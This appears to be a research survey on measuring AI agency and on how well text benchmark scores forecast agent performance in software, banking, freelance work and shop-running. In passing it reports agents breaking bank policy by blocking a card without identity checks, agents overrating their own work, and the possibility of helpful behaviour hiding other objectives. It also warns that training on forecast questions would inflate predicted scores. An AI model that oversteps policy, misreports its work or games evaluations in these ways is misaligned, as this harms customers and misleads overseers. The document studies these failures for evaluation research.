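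Empowerment may be more useful for finding the moments when an agent gains control. In another experiment, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could manage a shop. The average estimated empowerment was 0.27 bits for entering valid details and −0.09 for entering invalid ones. True average empowerment cannot be negative, so the second figure also shows the error in the estimates. Still, the method picked out the login without anyone labelling it as important.

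### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it with the formula

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result it would get if it fully used its abilities. Suppose random choices build towers averaging 15 cm, and a model measures well enough to average 17 cm. If it actually averages 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.75. A less skilled model that averages 16 cm, the most its abilities allow, would score 1.

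The researchers used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves this error. To estimate R_c, the researchers recorded the model's mistakes in a separate task of finding one block's height, then simulated how good its towers would be if it made mistakes of that size when choosing blocks.

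In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version it only had to name the best division. In another it also had to build the towers, while random actions replaced 20% of its own and Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. In the hardest version it also had to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but took only one. The researchers checked whether the longer text caused the decline and found that it did not.

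Goal-directedness also differed from raw performance. No model built the two towers perfectly in the version with interruptions, yet the same two leading models had very high goal-directedness because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a requested arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with a few exceptions, when the researchers measured how high models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

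This gives one reason why tests of separate skills may not predict action. Rearranging the formula gives

R = R₀ + GD × (R_c − R₀)

If random action scores 0, a model capable of 90 points with a goal-directedness of 0.6 would score 54, and one capable of 80 points with a goal-directedness of 0.9 would score 72. A test of their abilities would rank the first model higher, even though the second would do better in practice. This problem arises only when goal-directedness differs between models, as it did in these experiments.

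Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell well short of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its prompt, so some of what looks like lack of effort may come from other goals, since developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. Success is also limited evidence of what a model is pursuing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with other objectives may behave helpfully because doing so serves them.

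The experiments covered one simple environment and left out models trained to reason at length, which often invented the environment's responses. Developers have since trained agents on much longer tasks, so the study is better evidence that there can be a gap between having an ability and using it than of how large that gap is in current models.

### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

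Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that measuring a system's agency requires first making choices that the system itself does not determine. They call a set of these choices a reference frame. They divide agency into four properties, based largely on Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

An agent needs a boundary, but we can often draw it in several places. When someone pokes around with a stick, the stick could be part of the agent or part of its surroundings. In software, the agent could be the model alone or the model with its harness, and the harness affects how well the model performs. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a living thing draws its own boundary, because its parts keep one another going. If every agent needed an observer to mark it out, the observer, as an agent itself, would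 need another observer, and so on without end. This account fits a bacterium well but not a language model, whose parts do not maintain one another.

An agent must also be the source of its actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings and a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Abel and colleagues argue that identifying the source requires a causal model, and that someone has to choose which variables go into it. Kenton and colleagues accept that their own test depends on this choice. But the choice is limited, because a causal model that leaves out something important will make wrong predictions when we intervene.

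The next property is having a goal, and we can describe any behaviour as pursuing one. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Dennett proposes keeping only the goals that help us predict what a system does. MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives the zero reward a score of 0 because it doesn't help with prediction. They still have to choose which outcomes to consider, so their measure reduces the problem without removing it.

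Finally, an agent adapts to what happens to it. A program with a fixed rule, such as a language model with fixed parameters, gives different outputs for different inputs, so whether it is adaptive depends on whether we count changes in output or only changes in the rule. If we report that the model's outputs change and its rule does not, calling it adaptive adds no information.

If all four properties depend on a frame, so does agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and not a formal proof. Its weakest part is the description of the choices as arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose the ground as the frame, we can measure the speed and be wrong about it. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive power as one possible guide. In practice, a claim that one AI system has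 more agency than another means little unless both measurements use the same boundary, goal and outcomes.

### Scales of agency and autonomy in use

Some researchers describe agency on several scales. Alan Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic: how little its instructions specify, how directly it affects the world, how goal-directed it is and how far ahead it plans. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) grade systems on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), goal complexity and generality.

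These scales give each system a profile of grades. Our refund agent affects customers' money directly, but its instructions are detailed and it plans only a few steps ahead. An agent that advises a manager on how to increase sales has vaguer instructions and plans further ahead, but it affects the world only if the manager follows its advice. Neither is simply more agentic than the other, and averaging their grades would hide these differences. The grades also depend on people's judgement.

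Developers can measure autonomy more directly by studying how people use agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and 998,481 tool calls made through its general service for developers. The typical stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

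Anthropic noticed that this rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may also have been learning to trust the agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in.

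The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This is only weak evidence that it recognised its own uncertainty, because it may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments.

Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of the tool calls from 1, for closely following a person's instructions, to 10, for operating independently. Anthropic then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6, almost the same as trading cryptocurrency, at 7.7, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2. Sending reminders unsupervised takes little ability, so a high autonomy score is not evidence of a capable agent. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and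 only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

These figures cover a single company's customers, and Claude produced the ratings. Anthropic could not tell whether some actions, including the trades, were real or simulated. We also can't compare the lengths of the work sessions with time horizons, because time horizons are measured in human working time. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that people allow models less autonomy than the models could handle. If so, records of use understate what agents can do. Tests without real consequences, in turn, may overstate what people will trust agents to do.

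### What researchers can compute today

The measures differ greatly in how much access they require.

| Measure | What researchers need | Where they have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | A list of possible outcomes and the freedom to run other behaviours in the same environment | A grid of 40 squares |
| Causal test | Control over what actions do, and a way to let the system learn of changes | Small worked examples |
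| Empowerment | Many recorded attempts with varied goals | Mock websites and simulated customer service |
| Use of available abilities | A task whose parts they can test separately | Stacking simulated blocks |
| Autonomy in use | A provider's records | Claude Code and other agents built on Claude |

Empowerment is the easiest measure to add to an existing agent benchmark. On WebArena, Song and colleagues' method added about 5% to the cost of collecting the attempts, and its estimates stabilized with about half the data. Everitt and colleagues have published their code, so others can test new models on the block tasks. Extending their method to office work would require dividing each job into parts that someone can score separately.

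MacDermott and colleagues expect their calculation to become impractical in large environments. The full causal method is also demanding because it requires changing each part of the environment separately. A limited version, similar to Lv and colleagues' altered tools, is feasible for software agents.

None of these studies shows that a measure of agency predicts how well a model will do at a job. Everitt and colleagues think researchers should ideally measure goal-directedness on hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields before relying on it for prediction.

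## How well text scores forecast agent scores

Agent benchmarks are slower and more expensive to run than text tests, so several groups have tried to forecast agent scores from text scores. Their results are the most direct evidence on the ranking claim, which is that text scores put models in the same order as their ability to act. These results range from fairly accurate forecasts to almost no relationship between the two scores.

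### Early forecasts

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto made one of the first attempts in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They reduced models' text scores to a few principal components and forecast agent scores from those. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, the first component accounted for around 80% of the variation in text scores, and Ruan and colleagues used three. Such a forecast has the form

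score = σ(w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + b)

where each C is a model's value on one component and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch index. Researchers choose the ws and b to fit models that have already taken the agent benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 models. Each method starts from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. It then predicts a benchmark score directly or by first predicting a general measure of ability. That measure is either the first principal component or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two replies.

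The researchers tested the methods on past data by dividing the models into four groups by release date, fitting each method to the earlier groups and forecasting the next one. The best method used release date to predict the first component, then used that component to predict the benchmark score, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. The version that used Chatbot Arena ratings instead of the first component came second, at 9.5 points. Forecasting directly from release date gave an error of 12.5 points.

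All the benchmarks in this test were text tests, so the errors do not show how well the methods forecast action. Pimpale and colleagues then used Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast agents' scores. They predicted that by January 2026 the leading models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness and 87% with the best harnesses. The harness had already made a large difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% of the problems in their own simple harness and 62% in the best public one. A rating of written replies does not indicate which harness an agent will use, so a forecast of the agent's score has to specify one.

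### How PACE makes a forecast

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between text and agent scores more directly. It collected the scores of 14 leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on four agent benchmarks run in the same harness. The benchmarks were GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (whose bug reports include screenshots and diagrams) and SWT-Bench (where the agent writes tests that expose a bug). The models also answered 44,238 questions from 19 benchmarks that gave them no environment to act on. For each agent benchmark, *PACE* looked for 100 of these questions that forecast the score.

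The procedure first sets one model aside, then calculates, for each question, the rank correlation between the other 13 models' marks and their agent scores. A question that the seven best agents answer correctly and the six worst get wrong has a strong correlation, while one that every model answers correctly is useless. PACE ignores the correlation's sign because a question that good agents tend to miss is also informative.

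Some of the 100 questions come from the top of this list. The rest come from a second list, which multiplies the size of the correlation by the question's leverage,

hᵢ = Σ Vᵢc²

where Vᵢc measures how strongly question i reflects the c-th main pattern in the full table of marks. The patterns come from singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. Questions with high leverage reflect differences between models that also appear elsewhere in the pool.

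A regression then gives each question a weight. In simplified form, the forecast is

agent score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

where x is the model's mark on a question, usually 1 or 0. If there were only three questions, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, a model that answered the first and third correctly would have a forecast of 50%. Many different sets of 100 weights can fit 13 models perfectly, so the regression also penalises large weights. PACE makes a forecast from each list and combines the two.

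Finally, PACE forecasts the score of the model it set aside. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 14 times, setting aside a different model each time.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
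| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so an accuracy of 84% means about 14 pairs are in the wrong order. The method is also cheap. Most of the text questions cost about a cent or less each, while running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $600.

PACE's low average error makes its forecasts look better than they are. On SWE-bench Verified, Song and colleagues also tried Lasso, a standard regression method, whose forecasts had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the real scores. Lasso still missed by just 2.8 points on average, compared with 2.1 for PACE, which suggests that the models' scores were close together. Across all four benchmarks, a version of Lasso whose forecasts had no rank correlation with the real scores missed by an average of 7.5 points, about twice PACE's error.

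### Many questions and few models

With 44,238 questions and only 13 models, some questions will match the agent scores by luck. Even if none of the questions had anything to do with acting, hundreds could still have a rank correlation of 0.7 or stronger, positive or negative, with those scores. Lasso, for example, had an average error of 0.5 points and a rank correlation of 0.99 on the models used to fit it, but an error of 5.7 points and a correlation of 0.46 on left-out models.

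PACE lost much less accuracy on left-out models, which is good evidence that its forecasts are not just luck. But 11 of the 14 models had a closely related model among the other 13. When the researchers left out Claude Opus 4.6, for example, they kept Claude Opus 4.5. The test is therefore a better guide to how well PACE forecasts a new version of a familiar model than to how well it would forecast a new developer's first model. The figures are also imprecise, because with 14 models, a 95% interval around a correlation of 0.67 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

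The questions PACE selects don't always resemble the task. For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 came from visual puzzles and questions about images of web pages, although the agent works only with text. Song and colleagues explain that nearly all the models can handle simple coding questions, so harder visual questions separate them better. This is plausible, but some of those questions may also have correlated with agent scores by chance. Either way, PACE can forecast the score without measuring the skill.

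Along with ordinary exam questions, PACE's pool includes benchmarks that test whether a model can write a correct tool call, find a bug or work out a sequence of actions. PlanBench, which tests planning in writing, supplied 37 of the 100 questions used to forecast GAIA scores and 56 of those used for SWT-Bench. PACE is therefore stronger evidence that written tests of these skills forecast agent performance than that general writing skill does. Three of its four agent benchmarks concern software, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not work with other harnesses or for robots.

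### A weaker link with older tests

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, found hardly any useful relationship between text and agent scores. They studied 12 models whose developers had published scores for the base model, the version not yet trained to follow instructions. They compared the base models' scores on five older tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with the finished models' scores on software repair, command-line work and two kinds of customer service. Most of the correlations were weak and negative.

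On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, six of the base models scored between 86% and 88%. Their finished versions differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80% on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, yet it repaired software about as well as two models that scored above 92%.

This comparison tests something different from PACE, because developers trained the models further between the text test and the agent test. One developer might have trained its model heavily to repair software while another focused on conversation, and the earlier text scores can't reflect that difference. The scores also came from the developers' own reports, so some were missing and the harnesses sometimes differed.

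Qin and colleagues then built a text test that forecast agent scores much better. They turned single steps from records of successful work into questions. In some, the model reads a bug report and everything an agent has done so far, then chooses the best next step from several options. In others, it writes the next command. Base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

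Some of this success may come from shared subject matter, since many of the questions used bugs from the wider SWE-bench collection. But scores on questions about web research also correlated strongly with scores on software repair, which shared bugs can't explain. So when a question asks for a decision that agents have to make, a single written answer can help predict how well a model will act.

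### Reading long documents

Ten models' scores on three tests with very long documents showed consistently weak correlations with their scores as agents, even though agents also have to keep track of long records. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) report this in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, which measured agent scores on their own benchmark, General AgentBench, covering search, coding, reasoning and tool use. The main exception was a moderate correlation between a test of finding passages in long conversations and the benchmark's reasoning tasks, which ask for calculations from long documents and supply no tools of their own.

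Their result is hard to interpret because it does not show whether the two tests rank models in the same order. For each pair of models, they calculated the gap in text scores and the gap in agent scores, ignoring which model was ahead. If model A beats model B by 20 points on the text test and loses to it by 20 points as an agent, this method counts the two tests as agreeing.

In the average scores that Li and colleagues published, the ordinary correlation between text and agent performance is about 0.46 when agents have one large collection of tools for every kind of task. It is 0.69 when each task comes with only its own tools. Ten models are too few to show that these correlations differ. A text score can also mislead about an individual model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the ten on the long-document tests but only sixth as an agent with the full collection of tools.

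Li and colleagues suggest that the skills differ because a long-document test usually supplies a finished text and asks for a short answer, while an agent has to keep planning and writing commands as its record grows.

### How a narrow range lowers a correlation

The correlation between text ability and agent scores depends on which models researchers include. Suppose agent scores have two parts, one that rises linearly with text ability and one that comes from everything else, such as extra training on tools. If the correlation across all models is 0.9, text ability accounts for 81% (0.9²) of the variation in agent scores and everything else accounts for 19%.

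Now suppose we look only at models whose text abilities are a quarter as spread out. Variation depends on the square of the spread, so the part due to text ability falls from 81 to 81/16, or about 5. The other part stays at 19. Text ability now accounts for only about 5 out of 24, or 21%, and the correlation is √0.21, or about 0.46. Statisticians call this restriction of range. The general formula is

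r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where r is the correlation across all models, u is the narrower spread divided by the full spread, and r′ is the correlation in the narrower group.

| Spread of text ability compared with all models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.72 |
| A quarter | 0.46 |
| A tenth | 0.20 |

Restriction of range probably explains much of the weak result for MMLU. Those six base models score within two points of each other, so even a strong relationship across all models would be almost invisible among them. Chance could explain why so many of the correlations were negative, but restriction of range does not, because the formula never changes the sign. If the true correlation among 12 models is 0.2, the measured value will usually fall between −0.4 and 0.7. All the comparisons used the same models, so one unusual model could have pulled several correlations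 below zero.

The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and that everything else varies as much among strong models as among weak ones. The low correlation is still correct for a company choosing between the six best models, because it measures how well a text test separates those six. The high correlation is the one to use when asking whether text ability and the ability to act go together across models in general.

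### Banking tasks

Guo, Xu and colleagues reported a stricter test in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (October 2026). They studied 15 recent models from eight developers on the Banking tasks of τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers described each model with two sets of seven scores. The first set, its text profile, came from tests of understanding a task, finding information, knowledge, combining information from a long text, reasoning, judging its own answers and following format instructions. The second set came from 1,451 records of Banking attempts and covered seven operations:

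- interpreting the customer's goal
- keeping track of the situation
- planning
- choosing actions
- monitoring progress
- recovering from errors
- knowing when to stop

For each attempt, an automated grader marked each operation 0, 0.5 or 1, or left it unmarked if the attempt offered no chance to judge it. The grader could not see the model's name or whether the attempt had succeeded. No human independently checked the marks.

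The researchers then tried to forecast each model's average Banking score with ridge regression, which chooses the b and βs that minimise

Σ (y − b − β₁z₁ − … − βₖzₖ)² + α(β₁² + … + βₖ²)

where y is a model's Banking score and the zs are its text scores, its operation scores or both. The second term keeps the weights small, and α sets how strongly it does so. When forecasting a model, the researchers left out every model from the same developer, so the regression could not learn about Claude Opus 5 from Claude Sonnet 5.

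They measured the share of variation that each forecast explained with a form of R²,

1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the forecast and ȳ is the average score of the models used to fit the regression.

| Scores used for the forecast | Rank correlation | Average error (points) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of the other models) | – | 8.5 | 0% |
| Text profile | 0.42 | 6.9 | 38% |
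| Operations | 0.69 | 4.8 | 70% |
| Both | 0.78 | 4.6 | 73% |

The text profile was better than guessing the average but gave only a rough idea of the order. This result may be too favourable, because the researchers chose α after trying several values on the same 15 models. When they chose α using only the other developers' models, the text profile's error rose to 7.8 points, close to the 8.5 from guessing. The error from operations stayed at 4.8, and the error from both together rose to 6.1. The small advantage of adding text scores to operations therefore depends on the choice of α.

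Operations forecast Banking scores better than text scores do partly because the operation marks and the Banking scores come from the same attempts. An agent that chose the wrong action in an attempt probably lost marks on both. A fairer comparison would use operation marks from one set of tasks to forecast scores on another, preferably for a different kind of business. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one domain.

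### Skills that the text profile misses

Guo and colleagues also used the text profile to forecast how well models performed each operation. The forecasts were best for choosing actions (44% of the variation explained) and planning (41%), and worst for recovering from errors (17%) and knowing when to stop (15%). The rank correlations for single operations were only 0.10 to 0.32.

Text tests seldom require recovery or stopping. Poor measurement may also explain the result for recovery, since the grader could mark it only when an agent had made an error and had a chance to fix it. The researchers split the tasks into two groups and checked whether the same models did better or worse than forecast in both. The correlation between the two groups was 0.01 for recovery, so the departures from the forecast were mostly noise. It was 0.65 for stopping, so models differed consistently in a way that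 their text scores did not capture.

A single weak model accounts for much of the text profile's apparent success. MiniMax M3 scored 26.8 on task understanding, while every other model scored above 54, and it also had the lowest overall score for operations. The text profile explained 37% of the variation in overall operation scores. If we leave MiniMax M3 out of that calculation and keep the other forecasts the same, the figure falls to about 13%. Text scores distinguished one unusually weak model from the rest but did little to predict the order of the others, as we would expect from restriction of range.

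Gemini 3.1 Pro's text scores gave it the highest forecast of all 15 models for overall operations, 68.5, but its actual score was 54.8, the second lowest. The three Claude models did 5 to 8 points better than forecast. The differences between forecast and actual scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two groups of tasks, though the 95% interval ran from 0.30 to 0.84.

To examine the gap further, the researchers started three models from identical points in 18 tasks, with the same conversation and bank records. This meant that no model's errors could have come from its own mistakes before that point. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's policy at least once in six tasks, GLM-5.2 in three and Claude Fable 5 in one. In a task about a stolen card, Gemini permanently blocked the card without the required identity check in all three attempts. It did the same in three more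 attempts when the prompt told it to identify the relevant requirements before acting. The researchers had looked at some of these cases beforehand, so the counts may not be typical of Banking tasks.

This resembles the goal-directedness gap that Everitt and colleagues found with simulated blocks, where a model did worse when it had to combine skills than its performance on each skill predicted. The comparison is loose, because the text profile did not test the specific skills that the Banking tasks require.

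### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different text scores to forecast different kinds of action.

| Study | Models | Text scores | Agent tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 14 leading models | 100 questions chosen for each benchmark | Mostly software | 0.81 (rank) |
| Guo and colleagues | 15 models from eight developers | Seven scores chosen in advance | Banking service | 0.42 (rank) |
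| Li and colleagues | 10 models | Three long-document tests | Search, coding, reasoning and tool use | About 0.46 (ordinary) |
| Qin and colleagues | 12 base models and their finished versions | Five older tests, taken before further training | Software, command line and customer service | Weak, mostly negative |

The most important difference between the studies is probably how they chose their questions. PACE uses the questions that best matched agent scores in the past, while the other studies used whole tests designed for other purposes. Qin and colleagues show how much this choice matters, since their own questions about agents' next steps predicted agent scores for base models where ordinary exams had failed.

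How well text scores forecast agent scores probably also depends on the agent task. Developers train models heavily on software, and many text tests also reward coding skill. Serving a bank customer depends more on following a policy and stopping at the right time. The text profile was a poor predictor of stopping, and none of PACE's four agent benchmarks involves a customer.

A difference in range cannot explain the whole gap, because PACE found high correlations among leading models. But PACE's test was easier in one respect, because most of the models it left out were closely related to others in the data. Its correlations might fall if researchers left out all of a developer's models together, as Guo and colleagues did. Nobody has applied the two methods to the same models and tasks, so we can't say how much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.42 comes from each difference.

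Researchers could test PACE by fixing its questions and weights now, then using them to forecast the scores of models that developers have not yet released. The test should include models from new developers, an unfamiliar harness and some customer-service tasks. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models with a new design or a new kind of training, and recommend refitting the forecasts as models change.

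These studies compare existing models, so they do not test the progress claim that raising text scores leads to better action later. Testing it would require raising one model's text score and checking whether its agent score also rises. Song and colleagues warn that a developer who knew the 100 questions could train a model on them, which would raise its predicted agent score without making it a better agent.

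## What happens in paid work, clinics and laboratories

A text test that forecasts an agent benchmark score still only predicts the result of another test. Studies in paid work, clinics and laboratories are of two kinds. In some, a model does the work and people or programs judge the result. In others, the model only writes text and a person decides how to use it. If a model working alone does badly, the cause is the model or its harness, but in the second kind of study the model's advice can also be correct and still not help the person who asked for it.

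### Freelance projects

On freelance websites, a client sends a written brief and some files, and a professional sends back finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 such projects, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analyses. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set cost about $144,000.

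An agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Trained judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share they accept. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. Judges agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

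In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that models were already close to human level on shorter office tasks such as writing and web searches. Estimates of the automation rate based on those results, or on exam scores, would have been far too high.

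The rate has risen quickly since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 15, 20 and 38 projects. The five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck, but Fable 5's lead is probably real. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls had interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 projects, when its rate was 16.1%. Counting the other 22 as failures would have given 14.6%, still well above the other models.

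Part of the rise came from improvements to the harness as well as the models. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for changes, because agents tended to overrate their own work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

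With this much time and software, the remaining failures are probably due mostly to the models. One brief was for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A client who saw only the picture might not have noticed the problem until a builder needed the 3D model.

An automated judge made a similar mistake. The Center for AI Safety adjusted it to match human decisions on older models, then tested it on newer ones. It ranked the models much as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. An automated judge can therefore greatly overstate how often models succeed, even when it inspects the finished work.

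The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally, so Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much money agents would save:

saving = 1 − Σ min(human cost, AI cost) / Σ human cost

If an agent fails a project, its cost counts as infinite, so the total includes the human price for that project. Suppose humans charge $800 and $200 for two projects, and an agent can do only the cheaper one, for $20. The automation rate is 50%, but the total cost falls by 18%, from $1,000 to $820.

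On METR's software tasks, models succeed less often the longer a task takes people, but that was not true of these projects. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

The index also leaves out some of the hardest parts of freelancing, because its builders excluded projects that required talking to people, physical work or waiting to see whether something had succeeded. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems that improve on such benchmarks to become more useful in practice, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

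### Professional tasks with a checkable answer

Agents do better on professional work that a program can check. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of such work, built at the University of California, Berkeley, with help from more than 250 professionals. Its tasks include calculating legal fees from a billing register and finding out why a payment service has stopped working. A program compares the result with a reference hidden from the agent, which passes only if its work is complete and correct.

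According to PYMNTS's July article *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), the best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's programming harness Codex, completed 26.2% of the assignments. It completed 8.6% of the hardest assignments, and the average across all agents was 2.6%. In the paper's October revision, the average for the hardest tier is below 1%.

The three models in the July update of the Remote Labor Index also appear on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the 147 public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*.

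| Model | Freelance projects accepted | Professional tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 26.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 25.7% |

Fable 5 was clearly the best at freelance projects but slightly behind the others on the Berkeley tasks. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the test, warns that Anthropic may have served a weaker version of Fable 5 during the evaluation. The differences in the last column are also small enough that they could be due to chance. Still, GPT-5.5 passed about four times as many tasks on one test of paid work as on the other. If even one test of paid work predicts the success rate on another so poorly, a text score is unlikely to do better unless we already know how it relates to the particular job.

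Scores have risen since July. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which reports results on a newer version of the test, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 47.5%. Part of the increase comes from the change in tasks, since GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% on the old set and 42.6% on the new set of 122.

Many failures are near misses. When the graders gave partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4%. Nearly finished work is useful to an employer who has someone to complete it, but not to one who wants to send it straight to a client. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average, which again is not the share of tasks they completed.

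The harness accounts for some of the failures. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 21.1% of the original Berkeley tasks in the Cursor harness but 13.8% in Claude Code. How much a model reasons before acting probably matters more. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 30.3% of the original tasks, but 5.7% of the newer ones with its reasoning turned off.

### Running a shop

Running a shop, unlike finishing a project, requires an agent to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions for weeks. In *Project Vend*, which began in spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, supplied people to stock the shelves. The model chose the products, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers by text message.

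The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, the model's only reply was that it would keep the request in mind. The model also sold metal cubes below cost and kept offering discounts to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of the shop's customers.

For a second phase later in 2025, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent better tools for tracking stock and costs, and a procedure that made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop largely stopped losing money. Adding a second model as chief executive helped much less, and employees could still talk the agents into bad ideas, such as a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids.

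A model doesn't have to be advanced to know that selling below cost loses money, so a written business exam probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to please customers. The improvement in the second phase suggests that the setting mattered too. But Anthropic changed the model, tools and procedures together, in a single business with no comparison group, so the project cannot show how much each change contributed.

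### Inventing a method and speeding up research

AI research is an important case because models could help build their own successors. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had developed, which the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%.

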